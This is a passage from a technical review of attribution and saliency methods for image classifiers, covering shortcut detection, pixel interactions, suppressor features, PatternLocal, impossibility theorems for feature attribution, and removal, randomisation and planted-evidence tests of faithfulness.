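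To simulate a user who does not know about the shortcut, Adebayo and colleagues compared maps from faulty and normal networks on images without the tag. If the maps looked alike, nothing would alert the user to the fault. The similarity was 0.75 for guided backpropagation but only 0.35 to 0.39 for the other three methods, which is weak on the paper's scale. The maps from those three methods did differ between the networks, but they could not show the tag because it was not in the images.

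This is harder than the horse case. If a fifth of the images in a class carry a tag, a random sample of ten maps has an 89% chance of including at least one tagged image. If only 1% do, the chance is about 10%, and a method that sorts all the maps, such as SpRAy, becomes much more useful.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) responds more optimistically to Adebayo and colleagues, suggesting in its subtitle that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on this task.

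Adebayo and colleagues also tested whether people could find the shortcuts. They asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants received a warning about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median answers:

| Explanation | Normal, no warning | Normal, warning | Faulty, no warning | Faulty, warning |
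|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, participants who saw SmoothGrad maps gave the faulty classifier a 3, compared with a 4 from those who saw no explanation. The maps made them more doubtful, but a 3 is the middle of the scale, not a clear rejection. Warning participants who saw the maps did not lower their rating further. Only participants who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the classifier, and those scores require someone to name the suspected shortcut in advance.

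## What a sum over pixels leaves out

In the experiments with planted shortcuts, a map could mark a blurred background without showing that the blur mattered. This is partly because a pixel map has only one number per pixel, and some facts about a classifier can't be expressed that way, however well a method calculates the numbers.

### Combinations of pixels

A score can depend on pixels jointly. Here are three small classifiers:

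f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

g(x) = (x₁ + x₂)/2

h(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

All three give a black image a score of 0 and the image (1, 1) a score of 1. With a black reference, integrated gradients and Shapley values both produce the map (0.5, 0.5) for all three. But the classifiers react differently when one pixel turns black:

| Classifier | Score with both pixels | Score with either pixel alone | Map | Interaction |
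|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 1 | 0 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |
| g | 1 | 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 |
| h | 1 | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | −1 |

The classifier f requires both pixels, g adds them up, and h requires only one of them. The value 0.5 matches the effect of deleting a pixel only for g. Deleting one pixel removes the whole score for f and leaves the score unchanged for h.

The last column contains a pairwise interaction score. If v(S) is the score when only the pixels in S are visible, then

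I₁₂ = v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅)

The interaction between two pixels is the score they produce together minus the sum of what each produces alone. For f, the individual effects are both 0 and the interaction is 1. For h, the individual effects are both 1, and the interaction of −1 corrects for counting the same evidence twice. Shapley values hide this difference because they divide the interaction equally between the two pixels.

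Statisticians extend the idea to any number of inputs with functional ANOVA, which writes a function as a constant, plus a function of each input, plus a function of each pair, and so on:

f(x) = f₀ + Σᵢ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σᵢ<ⱼ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + …

*NObSP* (Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez, 2026) separates the effects of individual features from their interactions. Its method runs inputs with only one active feature through the network, estimates a curve for each feature, and leaves all the interactions in a single remainder. On artificial data with known curves, it scored 0.989 for reproducing them, compared with 0.966 for KernelSHAP and 0.922 for integrated gradients. The remainder shows how much of a prediction depends on interactions, but not which features interact.

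Finding the interacting pixels takes far more computation. A 28 × 28 digit has 306,936 pairs of pixels, and a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has about 1.26 billion. Dividing the photograph into a 14 × 14 grid reduces this to 19,110 pairs of regions, few enough to test if each pair needs only one extra evaluation.

One evaluation per pair may not be enough, because an interaction can depend on the other pixels. If the score is x₁x₂x₃ and all three pixels are 1, the interaction between the first two is 1 when the third is visible and 0 when it is black. A full account therefore also needs terms for triples, and a 14 × 14 grid has over 1.2 million of them. Interactions are also hard to display. Kauffmann and colleagues drew the strongest pairs as lines between two images, but thousands of lines would be unreadable.

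### Location and property

A map also doesn't show which property of a pixel or region the classifier responded to. Suppose one classifier computes the total brightness x₁ + x₂ and another computes the contrast x₁ − x₂. Both give the image (2, 0) a score of 2, and the map is (2, 0) in both cases. If the second pixel brightens to 1, the brightness score rises to 3 and the contrast score falls to 1.

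In a photograph of a school bus, high attribution values on the bus could reflect its colour, its outline, the texture of its paint or the position of the wheels below the windows. The last is a relation between locations, so it isn't contained in any one of them.

Even for one pixel, the map shows the contribution at the current brightness but not how it would change with brightness. A pixel with a value of 2 contributes 4 whether the classifier doubles or squares it, but a value of 3 would contribute 6 if doubled and 9 if squared. Caicedo and colleagues make this criticism of class activation maps, which highlight regions without showing how pixel values affect the prediction. Their method shows these effects as curves for tabular data, where each column has a fixed meaning, but it still produces class activation maps for photographs.

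To identify the property, someone has to change only that property in the image, for instance by repainting the bus. Swapping the letters on chest X-rays showed that the COVID-19 networks depended on the letters. It would take further edits to find out whether the networks responded to the letters' shape, size or brightness.

### Pixels that only cancel noise

Some pixels help a classifier without containing any evidence for or against the class. Suppose the first pixel records a signal s plus background brightness d, and the second records only the background:

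x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

The signal s and the background are independent. A classifier with the score x₁ − x₂ recovers s exactly. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) uses this example to introduce suppressors.

For s = 1 and d = 3, the image is (4, 3). The score is 1, and with a black reference the map is (4, −3). The second pixel gets a large negative value, although x₂ alone gives no information about s. If the background d rises to 10, the map becomes (11, −10) while the score stays at 1, so the map mostly shows background brightness.

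Using the second pixel helps the classifier. If s has a variance of 1 and d a variance of 9, the first pixel alone can account for only 10% of the variation in s, while the two pixels together account for all of it.

The suppressor still gets a share of the score when missing pixels are replaced with realistic values. If s and d are Gaussian with a mean of zero and these variances, the expected score is 0.4 given only x₁ = 4 and 0 given only x₂ = 3. The conditional Shapley values are then 0.7 for x₁ and 0.3 for the suppressor, x₂, which now counts as evidence for the class.

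Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give a noisier example, in which the class shifts only the first pixel, and the noise in the two pixels is correlated. The best linear classifier then has weights in the ratio

w₂/w₁ = −c · σ₁/σ₂

where c is the correlation and σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the noise. With variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the ratio is −1.01, so the pixel without class information gets slightly more weight than the pixel with it.

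The paper suggests that lighting, weather and objects in front of the main subject could act as suppressors in photographs. Its medical example is a disease related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a model may use a patient's age to determine whether a reading is unusual.

### Templates and patterns

For linear models, Haufe and other colleagues proposed a remedy in 2014, in a paper on brain imaging. They distinguish the template, which extracts a signal from an image, from the pattern, which describes how the signal appears in the image. As Gjølbye and colleagues explain, one can calculate the pattern a from the template w and the covariance matrix Σ of the pixels. For a single score y = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ,

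a = Σw / Var(y), or aᵢ = Cov(xᵢ, y) / Var(y)

In the background example, with variances of 1 and 9, the pixels have variances of 10 and 9 and a covariance of 9. The template is (1, −1), so the pattern is

(10 − 9, 9 − 9) / 1 = (1, 0)

When the signal rises by 1, the first pixel brightens by 1 and the second stays the same. The template needs a −1 at the second pixel to remove the background, but the pattern is 0 there because the signal doesn't affect that pixel.

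If the noise is independent and equally strong at every pixel, the best template has the same shape as the pattern it detects. That is why the difference between two letters could serve as both template and pattern in the eye-chart example. When the noise is correlated, the best template can look nothing like the pattern.

Brain researchers use the conversion so routinely that standard software includes it. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, for example, applies it to a model that reads people's decisions from magnetic recordings of brain activity. The model's raw weights can be large at places with no relevant activity because they cancel correlated noise. The study uses only the sizes of the converted values, because their signs can depend on arbitrary choices such as how the researchers label the classes.

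*Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017), by Kindermans and colleagues, brings the distinction to image classifiers. It splits an image into a signal and a distractor. In the background example, the signal part of (4, 3) is (1, 0) and the distractor is (3, 3). Multiplying by the template gives

(4, −3) = (1, 0) + (3, −3)

The distractor's contributions to the pixels of the map sum to zero, so checking that the map adds up to the score can't reveal them. The paper argues that an attribution method for deep networks should at least work for a linear model, and that deconvolution, guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation fail this test.

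Its two alternatives estimate a pattern for every unit from training data. PatternNet uses the patterns in place of the weights during the backward pass, to draw the signal that the network detected. PatternAttribution uses the products of weights and patterns, to show how much each part of the signal contributed. For one linear unit whose inputs have a mean of zero, the shares are

Tᵢ = wᵢaᵢy

They add up to y because Σᵢ wᵢCov(xᵢ, y) equals Var(y). In the example, the map is (1, 0).

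This solves the linear case, but a correct rule for each unit does not guarantee a good map of a deep network. Sixt and colleagues found that the maps from both methods, among others, converged towards a single pattern whatever the later layers computed. Gjølbye and colleagues add that the methods have shown weaknesses on non-linear tasks with suppressors.

### PatternLocal

PatternLocal, the method of Gjølbye and colleagues, avoids the backward pass. It works in three steps:

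1. Fit a linear model that imitates the classifier near the image, using an existing method such as LIME, which tests altered copies of the image. The fit gives local weights w.
2. Compute the linear model's output for the training images, giving more weight to those that resemble the image.
3. Calculate the covariance of each pixel or region with that output and divide by the output's variance. A small added constant keeps the result stable.

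The third step uses the linear model's output instead of the true labels, because the labels would explain the task and not the classifier.

The paper demonstrates the method on three pixels: x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d. The class depends on whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign, so a suitable score is

(x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃) = s₁s₂

The gradient is (s₂, s₁, s₁ − s₂). The third pixel contains only background, but its weight is usually nonzero. For s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 1, the gradient is (1, 2, 1) and PatternLocal's result is proportional to (1, 2, 0).

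This calculation uses the covariances of the whole data set. In a very small neighbourhood, the images are spread almost equally in all directions, so the covariances between pixels vanish and the pattern turns back into the template. PatternLocal therefore needs a neighbourhood small enough for the linear model to fit but large enough to show how the noise is correlated.

Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on artificial images in which block shapes determine the class and smooth noise creates suppressors. When the class depended on a combination of two shapes, or when the shapes moved and rotated, PatternLocal usually located the shapes better than LIME, integrated gradients and the other attribution methods. When the shapes moved in front of correlated noise, simple edge filters, which ignore the classifier, did as well or better. In another test on the combination task, the other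 methods got worse as the proportion of correlated noise increased, while PatternLocal stayed stable.

The results were weaker on brain scans with artificial lesions. The table gives two error measures, and lower is better for both. The distance is how far the map's values would have to move to match the lesions, as a fraction of the largest distance in the image. The share outside is the proportion of the map's total absolute value that lies outside the lesions. The last two columns count only values above 0.9 on a scale that ends at 1.

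| Method | Distance, whole map | Share outside, whole map | Distance, top values | Share outside, top values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 96.9% | 0.102 | 82.7% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 97.1% | 0.196 | 97.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 89.4% | 0.166 | 53.8% |
| Laplace edge filter | 0.131 | 95.6% | 0.185 | 100.0% |

Over the whole map, PatternLocal was barely better than LIME, and both did worse than the edge filter. When only the top values were counted, PatternLocal scored best on distance, but integrated gradients had a smaller share outside the lesions. That share varied greatly between scans. PatternLocal and LIME worked with whole regions here, which limits their precision.

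Gjølbye and colleagues also gave some methods help that a real user would lack. They chose the settings of PatternLocal, LIME, integrated gradients and one other method by comparing their maps with the known answers on separate images, and ran the rest, including the edge filters, with default settings. PatternLocal had four settings to adjust and LIME had one. PatternLocal also needs training images in which a given position shows roughly the same thing in each image, as in standardised medical scans but rarely in ordinary photographs.

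### Explaining the model or the data

Haufe and colleagues blame the confusion over suppressors on how researchers develop attribution methods. They say researchers usually invent an algorithm first and then look for uses, so the algorithm defines importance and nobody can tell when it is wrong. They want researchers to find out what users need to know, define the problem formally, and only then design a method and test it against known answers. They consider conditions such as sensitivity useful checks, but say these don't define a correct explanation.

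They propose one necessary condition for common uses of explanations, the statistical association property. If a method marks feature j as important, then feature j must be statistically associated with the target:

eⱼ indicates importance ⇒ xⱼ and y are not independent

Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, integrated gradients, LIME and Shapley values all violate this. Reading off the weights of a linear model violates it too, so a simple model can be as easy to misread as a complicated one.

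Taken literally, the condition is too strict for combinations of pixels. In PatternLocal's example, the class depends on whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign, so neither x₁ nor x₂ alone is associated with the class. A method with the property would have to give both zero, although together with x₃ they determine the class completely. PatternLocal rightly gives them weight, so it violates the property in the example meant to show its strengths. A better definition would have to distinguish a pixel that carries half of a combined signal from one that only removes noise.

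A more basic reply is that the classifier does use the suppressor. In the background example, setting x₂ to zero raises the score from 1 to 4. Someone who wants to know how a broken sensor would affect the classifier, or which pixels an attacker could exploit, needs to see x₂ in the map, so the pattern (1, 0) would mislead them.

The pattern can also mark pixels that the classifier ignores. If we add a third pixel that contains a copy of s but has a weight of zero, its covariance with the score equals the first pixel's. The pattern becomes (1, 0, 1), which violates the dummy condition. Multiplying the pattern by the weights, as PatternAttribution does, sets the third pixel's attribution to zero.

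Haufe and colleagues agree that most attribution methods aim to find the features a model uses, and that a developer who wants to delete unused inputs needs this list. But they question what "using" a feature means when the output is statistically independent of it. In the background example, natural changes in d alter both pixels equally and do not change the score. The score changes only if someone artificially alters x₂ by itself.

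The choice between fixed and realistic replacements for missing pixels raises a similar question. Sarpong and Commey note that the two give the same result only when the features are independent, which neighbouring pixels almost never are. Neither choice answers the question here, because the suppressor got a nonzero score with both, −3 with a black reference and 0.3 with realistic replacements.

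The dispute is therefore about whether to explain the model or the data. A map used to check a classifier should include suppressors, since leaving them out would hide part of the calculation. The pattern is closer to what a doctor wants when looking for where a disease shows in a scan.

The person checking the classifier still has to interpret the suppressors. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a hiring model that puts weight on a protected attribute such as sex. The model may be exploiting the attribute or removing its influence from other inputs. Similarly, a large value on the background of an X-ray could come from a shortcut or a harmless brightness correction. The map looks the same in both cases. To tell them apart, the person needs information about the training data, such as whether the background alone predicts the disease.

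### What a complete map cannot predict

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, in general, one cannot conclude from a pixel's positive value that brightening it would raise the score, or from a value of zero that the pixel doesn't matter. Many people draw these conclusions from a map. The paper quotes a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that a rule for admitting patients had no effect on survival overall.

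The theorem is about a user who wants to know how the score changes when pixel j moves by at most δ from its current value and the other pixels stay the same. The user considers two possible answers, such as "it rises" and "it falls", and has to choose between them using only the map. The assumptions are:

- The method is complete, measured from the average score of the references.
- The method is linear, which here means that if the score is a sum of one-pixel functions, each pixel gets the value that the method would give its own function alone.
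- At least some references differ from the image by more than δ at pixel j.
- The classifier comes from a class rich enough to include functions that follow either answer near the current value and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can compute such functions.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values with fixed or averaged references meet the conditions on the method. With a black reference, the third assumption excludes pixels that are black or nearly black.

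Now take any rule for choosing an answer from the map. Let p be its lowest probability of being right among the classifiers for which "it rises" is true, and q its lowest probability among those for which "it falls" is true. The theorem states that

p + q ≤ 1

Guessing by coin toss reaches the same limit, because it is right half the time in both cases. The theorem holds for any two answers that the class of classifiers can represent, including "it changes" and "it stays the same".

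The proof constructs classifiers that differ near the image but have the same map. Suppose the score depends on one pixel with a value of 1, the reference is black, and δ is 0.2. Here are three such classifiers, with straight lines between the values shown:

| Classifier | Score at 0 | Score at 0.8 | Score at 1 | Score at 1.2 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 |
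| Falling | 0 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Flat | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Completeness requires the attribution to equal the score at 1 minus the score at 0, which is 1 for all three classifiers. The attribution map is therefore the same whether brightening the pixel raises the score, lowers it or has no effect. We could also make the rising classifier's attribution zero by changing its score at 0 to 1, without changing its scores between 0.8 and 1.2. For images with more pixels, the proof uses classifiers that depend only on pixel j, and linearity reduces the problem to the one-pixel case.

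For all three classifiers, darkening the pixel all the way to black, the reference, lowers the score by 1, so the attribution of 1 is still correct for that change. The map fails when someone uses it to predict the effect of a small change.

The theorem also strengthens Srinivas and Fleuret's finding that completeness conflicts with weak dependence. A complete and linear method can't even come close to depending only on the local template, because its map would then contain information about small changes. Integrated gradients satisfies both completeness and linearity, so the theorem does not show that the usual conditions contradict one another, although Sarpong and Commey's summary suggests it does. It describes what the maps from such a method fail to show.

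A guarantee for every possible classifier is a demanding standard, since training may rarely produce the classifiers that break it, so Bilodeau and colleagues also study average behavior. For a simple family of one-pixel functions with a randomly drawn coefficient, the attribution and the derivative differ in sign more than a quarter of the time.

They then trained ten networks on each of several data sets and tested how well attribution methods predict whether slightly increasing a feature raises the output more than slightly decreasing it, and whether the output is unusually sensitive to small changes in the feature. Integrated gradients and Shapley values did about as well as guessing in almost all cases. On tabular data, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better.

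On images, however, every method performed close to chance, including those that the theorem does not cover. The experiment changed one pixel at a time, by up to 10% of its range, which usually has a tiny effect on an image classifier. The results show that none of the maps could predict such effects, but they give no reason to prefer gradients for images.

The theorem does not cover several cases. Complete and linear methods give the right answer for linear classifiers. The gradient is by definition reliable for extremely small changes. Conditional Shapley values would need a different proof, though Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result. A user who knows more about the classifier than the theorem assumes may be able to draw valid conclusions from the map.

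The most direct alternative is to change the pixel and run the classifier again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many random changes this takes if the score can't change faster than L times the pixel value. To detect an effect of size ε within a range δ, n trials succeed with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and never raise a false alarm. With L = 1, a range of 0.05 and an effect of 0.01, five trials are enough for a 92% chance of success. For the ten pixels of a small watermark, which can change in any combination, the number rises to roughly 20,000, and it continues to grow exponentially with the number of pixels. Testing every region of a photograph this way is impossible, so a user has to decide where to look first. In the horse photographs, the map pointed to the copyright tag, and two edits were enough to test it.

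## Testing whether a map matches the classifier

Researchers can test a single claim from a map, such as that a copyright tag matters, by editing the image and running the classifier again. Testing a whole map is harder because nobody has a correct map of a deep network to compare it with. Researchers therefore test faithfulness, the agreement between a map and what the classifier computes, indirectly. They remove pixels in the order the map ranks them, randomise the network's weights, plant evidence in a known place, or measure whether maps help people.

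### Why the sum is no test

Completeness can't replace these tests, because two maps with the correct sum can differ in almost everything else. Checking the sum can even miss programming errors. Kakati and Puhan deliberately put four faults into the code of MambaLIFT, their method for state-space models. One was a wrong derivative, which the program used only where a unit received the same input from the image as from the reference. The difference at such a unit is zero, so multiplying it by the wrong multiplier still gave zero and the sum stayed correct. They caught the fault by moving the reference very close to the image and checking whether the multipliers approached the gradient.

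Even correct code can produce different maps, depending on how it passes relevance back. Kakati and Puhan tried two other ways of passing relevance back through the model's memory, and both gave maps with the correct sum. The rank correlation with the standard maps was 0.94 for one and 0.54 for the other.

### Removal tests

Bach and colleagues ran an early removal test on handwritten digits. They turned blank pixels into ink, starting with the highest-ranked ones. Later tests usually average the classifier's output over all the removal steps.

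Schinagl and colleagues give formulas for the two most common ones, the deletion and insertion tests that they used to train their explainer. Let p be the probability of the class and N the number of pixels. Let x_del(k) be the image with its k highest-ranked pixels swapped for those of a replacement image, such as a black one. Let x_ins(k) be the replacement image with the same k pixels restored. Then

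deletion = (1/N) Σₖ p(x_del(k))

insertion = (1/N) Σₖ p(x_ins(k))

where k runs from 1 to N. A good map has a low deletion value and a high insertion value. A variant removes the lowest-ranked pixels first, and a good map then keeps the probability high for as long as possible.

We can apply both tests to the image (2, 1) in the two-pixel network, using the score instead of the probability and black as the replacement. If the map ranks the first pixel higher, deletion gives scores of 0 and 0, which average 0, and insertion gives 4 and 5, which average 4.5. If it ranks the second pixel higher, the average is 2 for deletion and 2.5 for insertion. Both tests therefore favour maps that rank the first pixel higher.

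Removal tests work with almost any classifier and don't require a known correct map for comparison. But they score a map by the classifier's response to damaged images, so the score also depends on how the images are damaged.

### The replacement colour

The replacement colour can determine which map does better in a removal test. For the image (0.5, 0), integrated gradients gave the map (0.5, 0) with a black reference and (0, 0.5) with a grey one. If the test also uses black, removing the first pixel lowers the score from 0.5 to 0 and removing the second changes nothing, so the first map does better. If it uses grey, the second map does better. The test can't show which reference was right, because it requires the same choice of colour.

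In large networks, the effect of the choice of replacement for deleted pixels varies. Schinagl and colleagues tested nine methods, plus a refined version of their own, on a vision transformer and 50,000 photographs, using black, the average colour and a blurred copy as replacements. The deletion values changed a good deal (from 0.120 with black to 0.162 with blur for their own method), but the methods kept the same order except for two nearly tied ones, which swapped places.

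The replacement mattered more for MambaLIFT and MambaLRP. In Kakati and Puhan's removal test on the larger model, the 95% confidence interval for MambaLIFT's lead ran from 0.03 to 0.16 with the average colour. With blur it ran from −0.03 to 0.09, so there may be no lead.

Using the same image as reference and replacement does not guarantee a good result either. On the smaller model, when the average colour was the replacement, integrated gradients scored 0.42 with that colour as its reference and 2.54 with four random-noise references.

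Settings can matter more than the choice of method. On images set aside for tuning, changing γ, the gamma rule's setting, raised MambaLIFT's result from 2.79 to 4.10 and MambaLRP's from 1.89 to 3.85. The two methods differed by much less than that. Kakati and Puhan chose γ for both methods using the same test, which makes the comparison fair. Tuning only one method could easily produce a lead of this size.

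Trędowicz and colleagues' method, SEAMS, searches for a small set of pixels that preserves the classifier's output when blurred and distorted content fills the rest of the image. On ten photographs, the probability of the class averaged 0.93 with a blurred copy filling the rest and 0.68 with grey. For a photograph of a spaniel, the probability was 0.93 with blur and 0.34 with grey, so the selected pixels were enough for the classifier only together with the blurred surroundings.

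### Retraining and better replacements

A drop in the score can mean that the removed pixels contained evidence, or only that the classifier wasn't trained on images with holes. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) tried to separate these explanations with a test called ROAR (remove and retrain), described in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. ROAR removes the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image and trains a new network on the result. Because the new network is trained on images with holes, a loss of accuracy should mean that information is missing. Many popular methods did no better than a random choice of pixels, but some methods that average over noisy copies of the image did better.

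However, because ROAR retrains the network, it measures whether the marked pixels contain information that the rest of the image lacks, which may have little to do with the original classifier. Suppose a classifier uses only the first pixel, and the second is always an exact copy of it. A faithful map attributes the whole decision to the first pixel. After ROAR removes that pixel, the new network learns to use the copy and is as accurate as before, so the faithful map appears worthless.

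The holes can also reveal the class. If a method marks a round area in pictures of balls and a long one in pictures of snakes, a network can recognise the class from the shape of the hole. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) showed in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* that this leak strongly affects removal tests. Their alternative, ROAD, fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. This makes the edges of the hole harder to detect, and ROAD does not require retraining the network.

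### The order of removal

Trędowicz and colleagues ran several removal tests on the same set of maps, which ten methods produced for the transformer ViT-B/16. The table shows six of the methods, with their rank among all ten in brackets. The values are average probabilities of the class, in per cent. Higher values are better, except in the third column of numbers, where lower values are better.

| Method | Least relevant first, average colour | Least relevant first, ROAD | Most relevant first, ROAD | Only top 10% kept, ROAD |
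|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAMS | 68.1 (1) | 80.2 (2) | 39.7 (4) | 74.2 (1) |
| DAVE | 61.9 (2) | 76.7 (4) | 64.7 (9) | 56.4 (2) |
| AttnLRP | 54.8 (7) | 76.6 (5) | 66.4 (10) | 54.8 (3) |
| Integrated gradients | 54.0 (8) | 83.1 (1) | 51.2 (6) | 51.0 (4) |
| Chefer-LRP | 55.7 (5, tied) | 71.6 (7) | 23.2 (1, tied) | 30.8 (6) |
| SmoothGrad | 40.2 (10) | 65.8 (10) | 52.7 (7) | 14.3 (10) |

The first two tests remove pixels in the same order and differ mainly in how they replace the removed pixels, but integrated gradients rises from eighth place to first. Part of this rise comes from negative values, which are at the bottom of the ranking. The test therefore removes evidence against the class first, which can raise the probability above its original level.

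Reversing the order of pixel removal also changes how the methods rank. Chefer-LRP ties for first place when the most relevant pixels are removed first and comes seventh when the least relevant are removed first. AttnLRP is last in one test and third in another. Across all ten methods, the rankings from the two ROAD tests that remove pixels in opposite orders have a correlation of −0.28.

This is possible because pixels can be sufficient for a decision without being necessary. In a photograph of several strawberries, one may be enough for the classifier. SEAMS tends to mark just one or a few, which works well if the test keeps only the marked pixels. If the test deletes them, the other strawberries remain and the score may not fall. DAVE marks all the strawberries, so it is at a disadvantage when the test keeps only a few pixels.

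Even a change to one method can improve one result and worsen another. On 100 images, increasing SEAMS's search from 50 to 500 steps raised its result with the average colour from 64.9 to 68.3, but when only the top 10% of pixels were kept, its result fell from 79.6 to 73.1.

The choice of images also matters. Schinagl and colleagues compared TIS, which removes sets of tokens, with MDA, which searches for the order of patches that does best in removal tests. On all 50,000 photographs, averaged over three replacements, the difference between the insertion and deletion scores was 0.496 for TIS and 0.456 for MDA. They then used the protocol of MDA's developers, which tests 5,000 photographs that the classifier is confident about, with blur for insertion and black for deletion. Under this protocol MDA scored higher than TIS, 0.624 to 0.565.

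### Comparing maps with random choices

Deleting or inserting pixels in random order is a useful control, and maps do not always beat it. In *AgroVisNet*, Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) trained a small network to recognise diseases of radish, potato and pointed gourd. It was right on 99.5% of test photographs. They tested Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ maps on 200 of these photographs, using a blurred copy of each as the replacement. Random deletion lowered the probability faster than deletion by either map, with a deletion value of 0.225 against 0.356 for Grad-CAM and 0.340 for Grad-CAM++. In the insertion test, both maps did better than the random order, with 0.932 and 0.925 against 0.902.

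Mandal and colleagues explain that the leaf fills most of the picture and its texture is informative everywhere. Deleting a compact region leaves the rest of the leaf intact, whereas random deletion damages all of it. They conclude that insertion is the more informative test for such images. They may be right, but the deletion test is of little use if researchers discount it whenever the maps fail.

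Another possible explanation is that replacing scattered pixels with blurred ones covered the photograph with speckles, which confused the network regardless of which pixels were replaced. This network is sensitive to noise. In a separate experiment, its accuracy stayed above 90% at the first four of five levels of blur but fell to 20% at the highest level of noise.

With ROAD, scattered pixels have the opposite effect. Trędowicz and colleagues kept 10% of the pixels and used ROAD to fill in the rest. On the transformer ViT-S/16, the probability of the class averaged 51.6% for randomly scattered pixels, 28.3% for pixels chosen by integrated gradients, 58.8% for pixels chosen by SEAMS, and 13.5% for a single box in the centre of the image. An even scatter works well because ROAD can reconstruct much of the picture from neighbouring pixels. Neither the scatter nor the box depends on the classifier,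 yet their results differ by 38 percentage points.

A map can also score well on a classifier it was not made for. The SEAMS masks for ViT-S/16 preserved 53.6% of the class probability on ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network, while integrated gradients maps computed for ConvNeXt-Tiny itself preserved 47.1%. Schinagl and colleagues trained an explainer for one transformer and applied it to another, where it scored 0.650. MDA, run directly on the second transformer, scored 0.624.

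Trędowicz and colleagues take the transfer as evidence that SEAMS does not merely exploit quirks of the network it was optimised on. This is reasonable, but the transfer also means that a good result does not establish that this classifier used the pixels the map highlights, since they may just be pixels that any good classifier could use.

### Randomising the network's weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced a test that replaces the network's trained weights with random ones instead of removing pixels. The experimenter usually starts with the last layer and works towards the first, computing a new map after each step. The network soon loses its ability to classify, so a map that stays the same can't be explaining what the network learned. In the paper's experiments, guided backpropagation largely failed this test, while the plain gradient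 and Grad-CAM passed. Methods that ignore the later layers, such as those that use the positive-only rule, fail for the reason described earlier.

The test is useful for rejecting methods, but passing it proves little. A program that draws new random noise for every image would pass, because its maps before and after randomisation would be unrelated. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) show in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* that uninformative maps can easily do well.

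They also show that a faithful map need not change completely. While the early layers keep their trained weights, units with large outputs are still likely to strongly influence the randomised layers above, so we should expect some similarity between the maps.

Multiplying by the pixel values can also keep the maps similar. If the blank pixels around a digit are zero, both gradient-times-input maps will show the digit's outline, even if their values inside it are unrelated.

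*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2023) proposes two revisions. One averages maps over noisy copies of the image before comparing them, to reduce the effect of noise in the maps. The other randomises the whole network at once and measures how much more complex the map becomes, so it needs no similarity measure. The second revision assumes that a random network produces a more disordered map.

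Researchers still use the test as a minimum requirement. When Mandal and colleagues randomised the last parts of their leaf network, the Grad-CAM maps became almost uniform. Trędowicz and colleagues randomised every weight and compared the SEAMS masks for 100 photographs before and after. The correlation averaged 0.28, against about 0.84 between repeated runs on the same trained network. This shows that SEAMS is not simply detecting edges, because an edge detector would have given the same mask both times. But class-probability masks for two different trained networks had a correlation of only 0.27, so a low correlation does not show that the second network has learned nothing.

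### Planted evidence

An experimenter who puts the evidence into the images knows where it is. Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *EXACT*, describe a platform that tests attribution methods on such images. One of its collections, XAI-TRIS, uses shapes made of four blocks, as in the game Tetris. A typical image is

x = α · shape + (1 − α) · background

where α sets how clearly the shape stands out. In the simplest task, the classifier has to tell a T in the top left from an L in the bottom right. In harder ones, the shape is multiplied with the background, moves and rotates, or appears together with a second shape whose sign matters. Each of the four tasks comes with three backgrounds, which are independent noise, smoothed noise and photographs.

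Both locations count as correct in the simplest task, because the absence of an L is as informative as the presence of a T. Clark and colleagues compare each map with the known locations in three ways:

- **Precision:** if k pixels contain evidence, the proportion of the map's top k pixels that are among them.
- **Earth mover's distance:** 1 minus the distance used in the PatternLocal tests, or how far the map's values would have to move as a fraction of the longest distance in the image.
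- **Mass accuracy:** the proportion of the map's total value that lies on the evidence.

These measures can score the same map very differently. In a 64 × 64 image, the longest distance between two pixels is about 89 pixels. A map that has the right shape but is shifted 10 pixels to one side, so that it doesn't overlap the evidence, scores 1 − 10/89 = 0.89 on the second measure and 0 on the other two.

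Clark and colleagues report that popular methods often do little or no better than random baselines and can do worse than simple edge filters. Equally accurate networks also gave different maps. In a related test on brain scans with artificial lesions, maps were better for networks with more pretraining, particularly pretraining on brain scans. An attribution method's test results therefore depend partly on the network it is used to explain.

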